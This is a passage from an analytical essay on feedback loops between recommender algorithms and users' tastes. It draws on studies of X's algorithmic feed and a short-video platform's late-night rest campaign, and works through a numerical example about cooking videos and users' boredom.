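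Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged. Their views on policy and current events also became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations on a combined index, though their party loyalty did not change. Switching from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on views.

A likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow new accounts. Among users who started on the chronological feed, 11.7 percent of those who were switched to the algorithm followed a conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. People keep following such accounts after the algorithm is turned off, so they continue to see the posts. This is another case of hysteresis, with the history stored in the lists of followed accounts.

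Another possible explanation for the asymmetry is that users who had chosen the chronological feed differ from those who had kept the default, and react differently to any change. The figures on followed accounts also come from only 556 people. Still, the result is a good reason not to infer from the Meta experiment that feed algorithms have no effect, since switching an algorithm off may not undo what it has already done.

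### A reminder to go to sleep

The closest thing to an impulse-response test on a live platform came from a short-video company's attempt to get people to spend less time on its app at night, which Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) studied in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*. Between 1 and 5 a.m., the company temporarily raised the ranking of videos in which celebrities encouraged viewers to get some rest. It chose the affected users at random, so the researchers could compare them with everyone else.

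Late-night use rose by 14.75 percent during the campaign week, and total use rose by 2.18 percent. Use stayed higher for several weeks after the company removed the boost.

Luo, Yao and Zhang think the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity videos. It rarely showed them such videos, so the little evidence it received of its error was too weak to change its policy. The campaign forced it to explore. After users watched the reminders, the retrained recommender showed them more celebrity content of other kinds. The company's records of what users saw and watched fit this account, though the experiment randomised the campaign but not the retraining.

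If this is right, the platform had been in a self-confirming equilibrium, and a single push moved it out. The recommender was still learning, so it could learn from the disturbance, whereas the Q-learning sellers were frozen and nearly always returned to their old prices. A regime that survives an impulse test with frozen policies may therefore not survive the same push when the programs can learn from it.

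### Who is stabilising whom?

The test used for the markets also applies to the cooking example. Suppose users' own interest in cooking rises permanently from 10 to 12 percent. If the recommender is not retrained and keeps cooking at 50 percent of the feed, viewing rises from 50 to 52 percent. If it retrains, viewing climbs to 60 percent. The feedback makes the effect of a lasting change in taste five times larger, so it does not regulate taste.

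Retraining does regulate the prediction error, bringing it back to zero where a frozen recommender's forecast would stay two points too low. In a sense, the platform keeps its forecasts accurate partly by changing the people it forecasts. The program reliably corrects its errors, but if we count the users as part of the system, we also see their tastes shift in whatever direction those corrections push them.

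The owner chose to minimise the error, so this regulation is partly designed. But unlike a thermostat's owner, who chooses the temperature, the platform's owner chose neither the 50 percent nor, probably, the effect on users' tastes. In the sleep campaign, a system trained on users' behaviour even defeated another of its owner's aims. An owner who wants to steer learners also has to keep responding to them. In *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025), a recommender guides Q-learners that choose between congested routes. If it always gives the same advice, they behave exactly as they would with no advice.

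Users' limits could provide regulation that nobody designed. Suppose people get tired of cooking videos once these fill more than 30 percent of the feed, and each further point lowers viewing by half a point. The share then settles at about 33 percent instead of 50. If users' interest rises permanently by two points, viewing goes up by only 1.3 points, compared with 2 if the recommender were frozen. Boredom makes the loop a regulator, serving the same function as the peak in the daisies' growth curve. If people reacted more than twice as strongly, each retraining would overshoot, and the share would swing up and down.

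*The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) models a more deliberate version, in which users know that content can influence them and watch less of it to protect their opinions. Mathematical analysis and simulations show that these users can prevent or limit unwanted shifts and still benefit from the platform. It is less clear whether many real people do this. The users of the short-video app did not tire of the extra content quickly enough to cancel the rise within weeks, and X's users kept following the accounts that the algorithm had led them to.

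Recommender platforms have the mutual dependence that Gaia-like regulation requires. Creators need viewers, viewers need something worth watching, and the platform needs both. This also brings recommender platforms closer than pricing markets to meeting accounts of goals that require a system's parts to maintain the whole. But if viewers get bored and leave, or creators can no longer earn a living, the owner will probably change the algorithm. To find out whether the loop can protect users' interest by itself, an experimenter would have to keep up a disturbance on a live platform for months and prevent the owner from stepping in.
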